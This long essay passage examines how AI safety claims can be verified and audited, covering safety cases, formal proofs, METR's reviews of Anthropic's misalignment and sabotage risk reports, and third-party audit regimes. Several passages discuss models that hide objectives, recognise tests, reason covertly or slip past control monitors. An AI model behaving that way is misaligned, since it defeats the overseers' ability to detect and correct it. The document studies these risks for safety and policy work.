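An independent body would set the minimum scores, and the verifier would publish the result even if the model failed the checks. The strongest objection is that a developer could train a model to pass the checks without the detected structure having any real effect on what the model does. Requiring three kinds of evidence makes this harder. But the trial could at first cover only models of about 7 to 70 billion parameters, well below the largest. It would also accept only claims that a test can decide, such as "the model reliably refuses detailed help with biological weapons in this setting". A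 claim that a model has no hidden objective would not qualify, although such claims are the reason Seth and Sankarapu want internal evidence.

Developments since their paper appeared in May 2026 support their caution about the methods. They had described Anthropic as an exception to a wider retreat from ambitious interpretability research. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes that retreat at Google DeepMind. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also moved away from trying to explain models completely, which had proved difficult, and towards safety work that could produce useful results within 18 months.

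One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what they are doing. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Internal evidence can therefore reveal some misbehaviour that tests would miss, but it can't yet prove that there is none.

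### Safety cases

When no single test can settle a claim, a developer can set out a safety case, a structured argument that connects the claim to several pieces of evidence. A small one for an insulin calculator on a hospital ward might look like this:

- **Claim:** The calculator will not cause a severe low in adults on this ward.
- **Argument:** It could do so only through one enormous dose or through ordinary dosing errors. A fixed cap blocks enormous doses, and ordinary errors rarely cause severe lows.
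- **Evidence:** Engineers have checked the code for the cap, and an auditor has found no severe low in 299 randomly sampled cases.

Laying the argument out this way lets a reviewer challenge each step separately. She can ask whether the 299 cases were representative, or whether "rarely" is enough to support "will not". She can also notice that two doses an hour apart, each below the cap, might together cause a severe low. The argument leaves this out, so the claim could be false even if all the evidence is sound.

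Small doubts also add up, because the chance that at least one step is wrong can be as high as the sum of the chances for each step. Ten steps, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, could leave a 10% doubt overall. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability that AI systems cause a catastrophe during a period of use. To reach that figure with ten necessary steps, a developer who can bound the total only by adding up the doubts would have to keep them to an average of 0.01% each, and few judgments about AI systems are that certain.

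Clymer and colleagues distinguish four types of argument that a developer could use for advanced AI.

| Argument | What it asserts | What the developer has to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | It fails tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, even after training on them | Testers may overlook a strategy or an added tool |
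| Control | Safeguards would stop it from causing one | Neither users nor the system can get around the safeguards | Testers may be less inventive than attackers |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause one but will not | It behaves as intended in many settings and will continue to do so | Rare inputs, or a system that waits for an opportunity |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it safe | The advisers are accurate and honest | Somebody must first show that the advisers are trustworthy |

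They expect developers to move down this list as systems become more capable. Inability arguments are already becoming harder to support. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and could not find an upper limit to its abilities. METR (2026) concluded that it would need more hard tasks to find one from testing alone.

Control arguments help an outside auditor because they turn part of an absence claim into a rate that testers can measure. Testers can make a model attempt forbidden actions and count how many its monitors catch. If the monitors catch all of 299 independent attempts, the auditor can be 95% confident that the miss rate for attempts of that kind is below 1%. The auditor can do this without knowing whether the model would ever make such an attempt by itself, but still has to consider whether a more capable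 model would think of a method that the testers did not.

Critics of safety cases argue that they encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson warned that safety cases often omit important dangers and that reviewers may not notice. Charles Haddon-Cave found this in his 2009 inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, which killed 14 people in Afghanistan in 2006. The people preparing its safety case had assumed that this type of aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise.

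Haddon-Cave proposed calling the document a "risk case" so that its writers would look for ways the system could fail. Clymer and colleagues go further and propose that independent experts write a separate risk case, that the two sides argue in front of the evaluators, and that regulators fund the critics well enough to match the developer's effort. This seems the better remedy, since a new title does little to change the writers' incentives. But critics can find an omission only if they know enough about the system, so they would also need access to it.

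OpenAI introduced safety cases for its own models in 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. These reviews can stop a model that lacks good evidence, but the Nimrod criticism applies strongly whenever the organisation that writes a safety case also decides whether to accept it.

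### Formal proof

A mathematical proof can cover every case that fits its assumptions, including cases that no tester thought of. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems around such proofs. The approach has three parts: a specification of what must not happen, a model of how the system's actions affect the world, and a verifier that produces a proof others can check.

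A simple version for the insulin calculator uses the correction factor CF, which is how much one unit of insulin lowers blood sugar. G is a patient's blood sugar between meals, when it is at least 70 mg/dL.

- **Specification:** Blood sugar must not fall below 70 mg/dL.
- **World model:** After a dose d, blood sugar settles at G − CF × d, and CF is never more than some maximum, CFmax.
- **Safeguard:** Whatever dose the learned system suggests, the software gives no more than (G − 70) / CFmax.

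The proof takes one line. The largest permitted dose lowers blood sugar by CF × (G − 70) / CFmax, which is at most G − 70 because CF is no greater than CFmax, so blood sugar stays at or above 70. The proof holds for any dose the learned system suggests, so nobody has to understand the system.

If G is 190 and CFmax is 40, the cap is three units. But if exercise makes the patient unusually sensitive to insulin, so that each unit lowers blood sugar by 50, three units bring it down to 40, which is dangerously low. The proof is valid, but its model of the patient is wrong. The specification is also incomplete, because a calculator that never gave any insulin would satisfy it.

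Engineers can make the model more cautious. With CFmax at 80, the cap would be 1.5 units and the patient would stay at or above 115 after exercise. But on an ordinary day, when a unit lowers blood sugar by 40, the same cap would leave the patient at 130 or more, above the target of 108. Engineers can also watch for readings that contradict the model and switch to a fallback when they appear. Both measures help with a variable that somebody has thought to include.

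Ordinary software can have bugs even when the proofs about it hold. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that developers had proved correct. It found 16 bugs, all caused by wrong assumptions about the surrounding software, the specification or the verification tools, and none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

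Proofs about learned networks themselves have become more practical, although the kind that Zhong and colleagues describe covers only small changes to a single input. AI systems can now also write long mathematical proofs that pass automatic checkers, so producing proofs is getting easier, but specifying what they should prove is still a large obstacle. Engineers can define a minimum blood sugar or a safe distance between cars, but nobody has a formula that identifies every text that would help someone build a weapon, and no model of the world predicts what readers will do with such a text. For general-purpose models, formal proof seems most promising for the parts around the model, such as the software that restricts which files and networks it can reach.

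### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The most detailed public attempts to defend an absence claim are Anthropic's reports on the risk of catastrophe from its own models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, partly covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

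The argument for this rating combines several of the types that Clymer and colleagues describe:

- **Inability:** The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can use covertly.
- **Trustworthiness:** It is very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that nobody has discovered.
- **Control:** If a model did have such misalignment, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

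Anthropic supports the trustworthiness claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It rates undiscovered misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each of these four grounds, and "very unlikely" on all of them combined. Combining them this way is reasonable if the grounds are largely independent. But if models can hide their aims from tests, both the record of earlier models and the tests of current ones become less reliable. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

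METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

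METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The examples withheld from the public made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. METR therefore accepted the conclusion mostly on the basis of an inability argument and left the trustworthiness claim unproved.

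Earlier reviews had followed a similar pattern. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR thought that misaligned reasoning could have escaped Anthropic's tests but judged this unlikely, partly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. It called several supporting claims weak and relied partly on weeks of public use without a major incident, although a delayed or well-concealed failure would produce the same record.

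In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the claim on that evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. The review improved the argument by exposing errors and weak steps, but did not overturn its conclusion.

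A safety argument based on a model's inability to cause harm holds only until the model gains that ability, which may be soon. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on much deeper access to Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

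Deeper access made METR's judgment better informed but harder for anyone else to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could have helped other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

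## Who checks the auditors, and what have compulsory audits achieved?

METR saw evidence about Anthropic's models that the public may not see, so readers of its reviews have to trust METR. All audits depend on such trust, but the way most companies hire auditors gives readers little reason for it. The audited company usually chooses the auditor, pays it and receives its report. An auditor that finds too many faults may lose the client, and other companies may then avoid hiring it.

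Banning fees that depend on the result removes only part of this conflict of interest. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $1 million a year and would normally keep it for another four years. If a critical report halves the auditor's chance of still working for the developer in each of those years, the auditor loses $2 million in expected fees, even though this year's fee is the same either way.

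Credit ratings provide some evidence of the effect. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. In 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, the United States created a body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. But companies still choose and pay their auditors.

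### An experiment on who pays

The best evidence on what happens when they no longer do comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have needed a yearly outside audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years running, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants hired and paid their own auditors, and hardly anyone checked the work. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), less than the cost of taking the measurements.

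Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a trial covering all 473 eligible plants around the state's two largest cities. They randomly put 233 of them under a new system for the audits of 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
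3. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' figures were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' figures. The auditors had apparently made up numbers that would not attract attention.

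Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than in the comparison group, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The estimate depends partly on a few extreme polluters in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

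However, the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Pollution can fall without bringing plants into compliance. For example, among plants whose waste water received no further treatment, the average reading for organic waste was 191 milligrams per litre, and the limit was 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations, or about 43 milligrams per litre, would leave the average plant at nearly five times the limit.

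The trial had too few plants to test the four changes separately, so it cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The changes also seem to depend on one another. A central fund does not stop a plant from picking a lenient auditor if the plant can still choose, and a randomly assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the measurements.

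Two features of Gujarat made the reform easier than it would be for many AI systems. First, the colleges could measure the same pollution again a few days later. A regulator could similarly ask a second auditor to test a dosing tool on a fresh sample of cases, but no second auditor can directly measure whether a model has a hidden objective. Second, Gujarat's regulator was already willing to act on bad reports, and honest audits would probably have changed less if it had ignored them. In the year before the trial, about a tenth of the plants had their utilities cut off at least once.

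3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* credits the regulator's involvement from the start with helping the findings to influence policy.

### A certifier that never tested the product

An auditor can also fail without falsifying anything. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. Under EU law, PIP needed approval of its quality system from a notified body, a private certifier designated by a national government. PIP chose and paid the German certifier TÜV Rheinland.

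According to a 2017 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice, the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 but never inspected its business records or ordered tests on the implants. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the visits. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, by which time about 300,000 women worldwide had received the implants.

A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud, and TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too. But a woman who sued the certifier argued that it would have discovered the switch if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records, but had to investigate if they saw signs of a problem. A certifier that competes for manufacturers' business has little reason to check more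 than the rules require.

The EU now requires notified bodies to visit medical device makers unannounced at least once every five years, but manufacturers still choose and pay these bodies. An AI auditor that reads a developer's safety documents but never tests the model is in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland was.

### New York's hiring audits

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool and publish a summary of the audit.

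The summary gives the share of people the tool selects from each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For tools that produce scores, it gives the share of each group scoring above the median. It also gives each group's impact ratio, which the four-fifths rule compares with 0.8.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. Other discrimination laws still apply, though, and a low published ratio may give people evidence to sue the employer. The city's maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost much more. *Null Compliance* (2024) argues that employers therefore have a strong incentive not to find out or publish how their tools perform.

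For that study, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers soon after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to job seekers from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. The law applies only if an employer relies entirely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit, and each employer judges for itself whether the law applies. The study calls this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one.

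For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published by early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. *Null Compliance* had reported that nearly all ratios were above 0.8. Both findings can be true because one audit contains many ratios. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 56% chance of containing at least one.

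The audits are weak evidence of whether a tool is biased. Employers can rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, so an employer's published audit may include few or none of its own applicants. When there is too little real data, auditors can use test data, as 16% of the reports did. Some auditors gave made-up applicants random scores, which come out roughly equal for every group however biased the real tool is.

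Missing information about applicants is a more common problem, and 83% of audits reported some. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much it could matter by supposing that all the applicants with missing information belonged to one group:

lowest possible rate = selected / (known applicants + missing applicants)

highest possible rate = (selected + missing applicants) / (known applicants + missing applicants)

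Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 women and half of the men, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. If another 25 applicants did not state their sex, the true rate for women could be from 36% to 56%, and the ratio from 0.72 to 1.12. In the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing information, 70% of ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. This worst case is deliberately extreme, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%.

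Some auditors and software vendors nevertheless drew sweeping conclusions. One auditor wrote that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

The city did little to check this work. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection waited mainly for complaints, and the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the Comptroller's findings for the law's first two years:

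- The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one case of non-compliance. In the same set, the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential ones.
- Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department.
- The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

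The Comptroller's 17 cases are potential violations that no court has tested, but the gap is too wide to be explained by differences of opinion alone. The department has agreed to follow most of the recommendations. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt advise employers to prepare for stronger enforcement, although their firm sells these audits and so would benefit.

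Local Law 144 has produced public data that would not otherwise exist and has created work for a new group of auditors. Nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination. *Null Compliance* points out that researchers don't know how many employers use the tools it covers, so they cannot measure any change.

### Europe's audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act sets stricter audit rules. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor may not charge a fee that depends on the result, audit a client that bought related consulting services from it in the previous year, or audit the same client for more than ten years in a row.

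The Act lists the platform's duties, such as assessing the risks its service creates, and the auditor gives a conclusion on each. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The first reports appeared in late 2024, and many services received a negative overall opinion even though their auditors thought the services met most of their duties. A platform that fails one duty out of 50 gets the same overall opinion as one that fails them all, so the conclusions on individual duties are more informative. A platform without a fully positive report has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. New York's law has no similar requirement.

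Critics object that platforms supply the benchmarks auditors judge them by, and that many conclusions are more about procedures than effects. An auditor may confirm that a platform assessed the risks to teenagers without finding out whether its recommendations harm them. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021), before the Act became law, that auditors would depend on a few very large clients. There are only about two dozen possible clients, so an auditor that loses one cannot easily find another.

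The European Commission can investigate platforms itself and need not accept an auditor's conclusion. That gives auditors some reason to be careful, since an investigation may reveal what they missed. But the Commission does not routinely repeat a random share of auditors' tests, which the engineering colleges in Gujarat did.

### The US laws of 2026

Illinois has passed the first US state law to require outside audits of the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), after the state's House passed it 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the new duty to the European platform audits and describes it as a shift from asking companies to document their safety processes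 to asking them to show that the processes work.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From January 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but no payment may depend on the results.

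The auditor must receive all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and can forbid copying or note-taking. The audit report must describe any material departures from the law, the methods used and the auditor's conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

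The audit checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, which include publishing a safety framework and following it. The developer writes that framework and sets its thresholds, so a company could follow a lax framework and still get a clean report. The Act does not require anyone to repeat the auditor's work, and state officials are entitled only to a copy of the report with any redactions the Act lets the developer make. Even so, an outside auditor with access to internal documents could catch a company that ignores its own promises. Current US state laws mostly rely on the company's own reports and on whistleblowers to reveal this.

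California's audit scheme is voluntary. The final text of SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026 and reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates an AI system to hire an assessor or undergo an audit. Some press reports wrongly say that it makes audits compulsory. By January 2028, a state agency must decide how auditors can apply for designation as independent verification organisations (IVOs), what they must show to qualify, and when to suspend or remove them. An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but the payment may not depend on the result. It must remain free of the company's control and report every year on its methods and any changes in its funding.

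The confusion may come partly from the bill's history. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a January version that would have created a new state commission for AI safety. It lists Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, as the bill's source. The version analysed on 1 July in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) still included the commission. The final law gives a much smaller job to an existing agency, which must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

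Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second bill, AB 1405, on the same day. CIO Dive reports that it creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The state has until 2029 to set up the registry. Connecticut has chosen a pilot programme for independent verification, and Virginia has ordered a study.

| Scheme | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What the auditor checks against | Who checks the auditor's work |
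|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | Legal pollution limits | The regulator, very little |
| Gujarat, trial | Random assignment, central fund | Legal pollution limits | Engineering colleges repeat 20% of readings |
| New York City | The employer | No pass mark | A city department, mainly after complaints |
| EU platforms | The platform | The platform's legal duties | The European Commission, if it investigates |
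| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The Act and the developer's own framework | No routine check |
| California's SB 813 | The company, if it wants an assessment | Standards still under development | A state agency that can withdraw the designation |

All the algorithm audit schemes in the table let the audited company choose its auditor, and none has adopted Gujarat's central fund or random assignment. Bans on result-based pay are worth having, but they do not cover the $2 million of future fees in the earlier example.

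### Licensed private verifiers

The idea behind IVOs comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who set it out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI and cannot update them fast enough, while companies that regulate themselves answer to nobody. They propose a market in between:

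1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve this outcome.
3. AI companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they may choose which one.
4. The government measures the results and takes away the licence of any regulator that falls short.

Private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching the same outcome, and could hire specialists at salaries governments can't match. The government would still set the tolerance, the decision that most needs public authority.

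If companies can choose their regulator, the risk is that they will prefer one that requires less, and that regulators will lower their requirements to attract customers. Gujarat's old system was a market of this kind, in which clients paid licensed auditors too little to cover the work.

Hadfield and Clark reply that leniency would not pay if the government checked outcomes and withdrew licences. Whether this works depends on how often the government catches bad work. A private regulator gains from honesty only if

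chance of losing the licence × value of the licence > gain from leniency

If an auditor earns $2 million from leniency and the government has a 20% chance of catching it, the threat of losing its licence deters it only if the licence is worth more than $10 million. New York's department found roughly one in 17 of the problems that the Comptroller found. At that detection rate, the licence would have to be worth more than $34 million. Repeating some of the auditor's readings makes detection much more likely. If inspectors repeat a random fifth of all readings, an auditor that falsifies ten has an 89% chance of having at least one exposed.

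The government also has to be able to see the outcome. Crashes and dosing errors happen often enough for the government to compare the records of different private regulators' clients. Catastrophes from advanced AI are so rare that a careless regulator could keep a perfect record for years. For these, the government would have to judge the regulator's methods directly, which requires much of the expertise it was assumed to lack.

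*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) mathematically models companies and private regulators that copy whatever strategy pays best. In this model, rewarding regulators only for catching unsafe companies works badly. Companies learn to behave safely when regulators watch closely, the rewards then disappear, and regulators stop investing in better methods. Paying regulators by default and withholding the money if they miss something they should have caught works better. This result is theoretical, but the accuracy bonuses in Gujarat worked in much the same way, since an auditor's pay depended on whether a second measurement agreed with the first.

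The two approaches are in tension because Hadfield and Clark rely on companies choosing their regulator, and the Gujarat trial took that choice away. A compromise would be to let verifiers compete for a licence and then assign them to companies at random, giving more work to those whose results hold up when others repeat them, so that competition rewards accuracy. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes a related proposal for a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, because AI companies now either run their own evaluations or choose who does. Random assignment would be harder for frontier models than for textile plants, since only a few organisations can evaluate such models and some of them may have worked for a competitor.

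SB 813 adopts only one part of the theory, state designation of verifiers. It sets no outcome for them to achieve, and nobody has to hire one. Companies that expect a good report are the most likely to volunteer. The scheme is a reasonable way to build a profession of verifiers, but it cannot protect anyone from a developer that doesn't take part.

### Influence without a fee

Evaluators can depend on AI companies even when the companies don't pay them. On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter asking all frontier AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) goes further than the Illinois law in several ways. Under its conditions, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it. The evaluator should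 keep full editorial control, and companies should host several organisations and let them say where they disagree.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes the Forum's more detailed independence standard, AEF-1. In his reading, its employment check misses recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard calls for evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under evaluation but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them, and it lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also argues that no such standard can deal with the problem of access, because an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient even if it has never taken a payment.

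His tone is mocking and his main example is a cartoonish family of investors and evaluators, but most of these gaps would be easy to close with longer waiting periods and fuller disclosure. Access is the hardest to fix because companies decide who comes in. A law that gives the auditor a right of entry, as Illinois does for the auditor a developer has hired, solves only part of the problem, because the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year.

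Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the same worry about national policy, describing a "giant loophole" in the White House's AI accord and asking who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from strict accreditation rules, though this interest doesn't invalidate the question.

### Is it too early?

The software industry objects that state audit schemes are premature. The objection has some force, because auditors need a standard to audit against and many AI risks have no agreed test. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which often criticises the industry, agrees in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. It adds that people disagree about which risks matter most and that nobody can easily predict how customers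 will use a system. If a state requires audits before these problems are solved, companies may get certificates that mean little but that the public takes seriously.

But waiting to require audits has a drawback too, because auditors are unlikely to develop common methods without regular work. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes existing AI assurance work as fragmented and largely ad hoc. The new laws also allow time for preparation, with the first Illinois audits due in 2028. In Europe, the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that its AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent these evaluators should be.

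The objection is also much weaker for some systems than for others. Auditors already know how to measure a hiring tool's selection rates or a dosing tool's failure rate. New York's audits suffered from missing data, vague rules on coverage and weak enforcement, and waiting for better science would not have fixed any of these problems.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) sets out eight conditions for effective assessment. They are meant to prevent schemes that overlook the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The Illinois law is open to the second criticism because its audits concern catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident. Such an audit would not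 cover a hiring tool that wrongly rejects thousands of applicants.

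## What happens to a guarantee when the system or the world changes?

Illinois will require an audit once a year, but a developer may change its model many times between audits. An audit result describes one version of a system under one set of conditions. Hoeffding's inequality and the exact binomial bound apply to future cases only if those cases come from the same source as the test cases and the same system handles both. If a developer retrains a dosing tool after 299 clean cases, the auditor has good evidence only about the earlier version.

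A change in how often each situation occurs is fairly easy to handle. If patients start to exercise more, an auditor who knows how often a dosing tool fails after exercise and after ordinary meals can recalculate the overall failure rate. A new glucose sensor that reads slightly high is a harder problem, because it changes both rates and the old records do not contain the new ones.

A guarantee can include a margin for unknown changes, but the margin may have to be large. If a tenth of cases change in some unknown way, a tool with a failure rate of 1.5% could end up failing in as many as 11.5% of cases. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, try to keep the margin smaller for vehicles that move among pedestrians and other traffic. Their planner predicts where everyone will go and keeps a distance from each prediction:

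distance = C + Δ(r)

C comes from past prediction errors. Δ(r) is an extra allowance that grows with r, the largest difference between old and new conditions under which the guarantee must still hold. The vehicle also observes a condition such as traffic density and uses artificial data generated for it, so r only has to cover the remaining difference. In simulations, a planner without these additions broke the safety limit more often. But somebody has to choose r in advance, and data from the old conditions cannot show how different the new ones will be.

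### Safe in training, unsafe on new patients

In Thomas and colleagues' insulin experiment, the algorithm treated the same simulated patient it had learned from. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested algorithms on new simulated patients in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained eight algorithms designed to respect safety limits, across three kinds of diabetes treatment and three age groups, for a total of 72 combinations. Each policy learned from one simulated patient and then treated others of the same type for seven simulated days.

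The limits were at least 80% of the time in the healthy range (70 to 180 mg/dL) and a score below 5 on an index of clinical risk. On the training patients, seven of the eight algorithms met both limits on average, with 83% to 89% of the time in range. The eighth performed badly even in training. On new patients, none of the seven met either limit. Their time in range fell to 74–78%, and their risk scores rose to 5.7–6.6.

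Training on a single patient is a severe test, and a developer with records from hundreds of patients would probably see a smaller drop. These algorithms also limit average harm during training and do not run a Seldonian safety test, but that test would not have solved the problem, because a guarantee computed from one patient's data covers only that patient.

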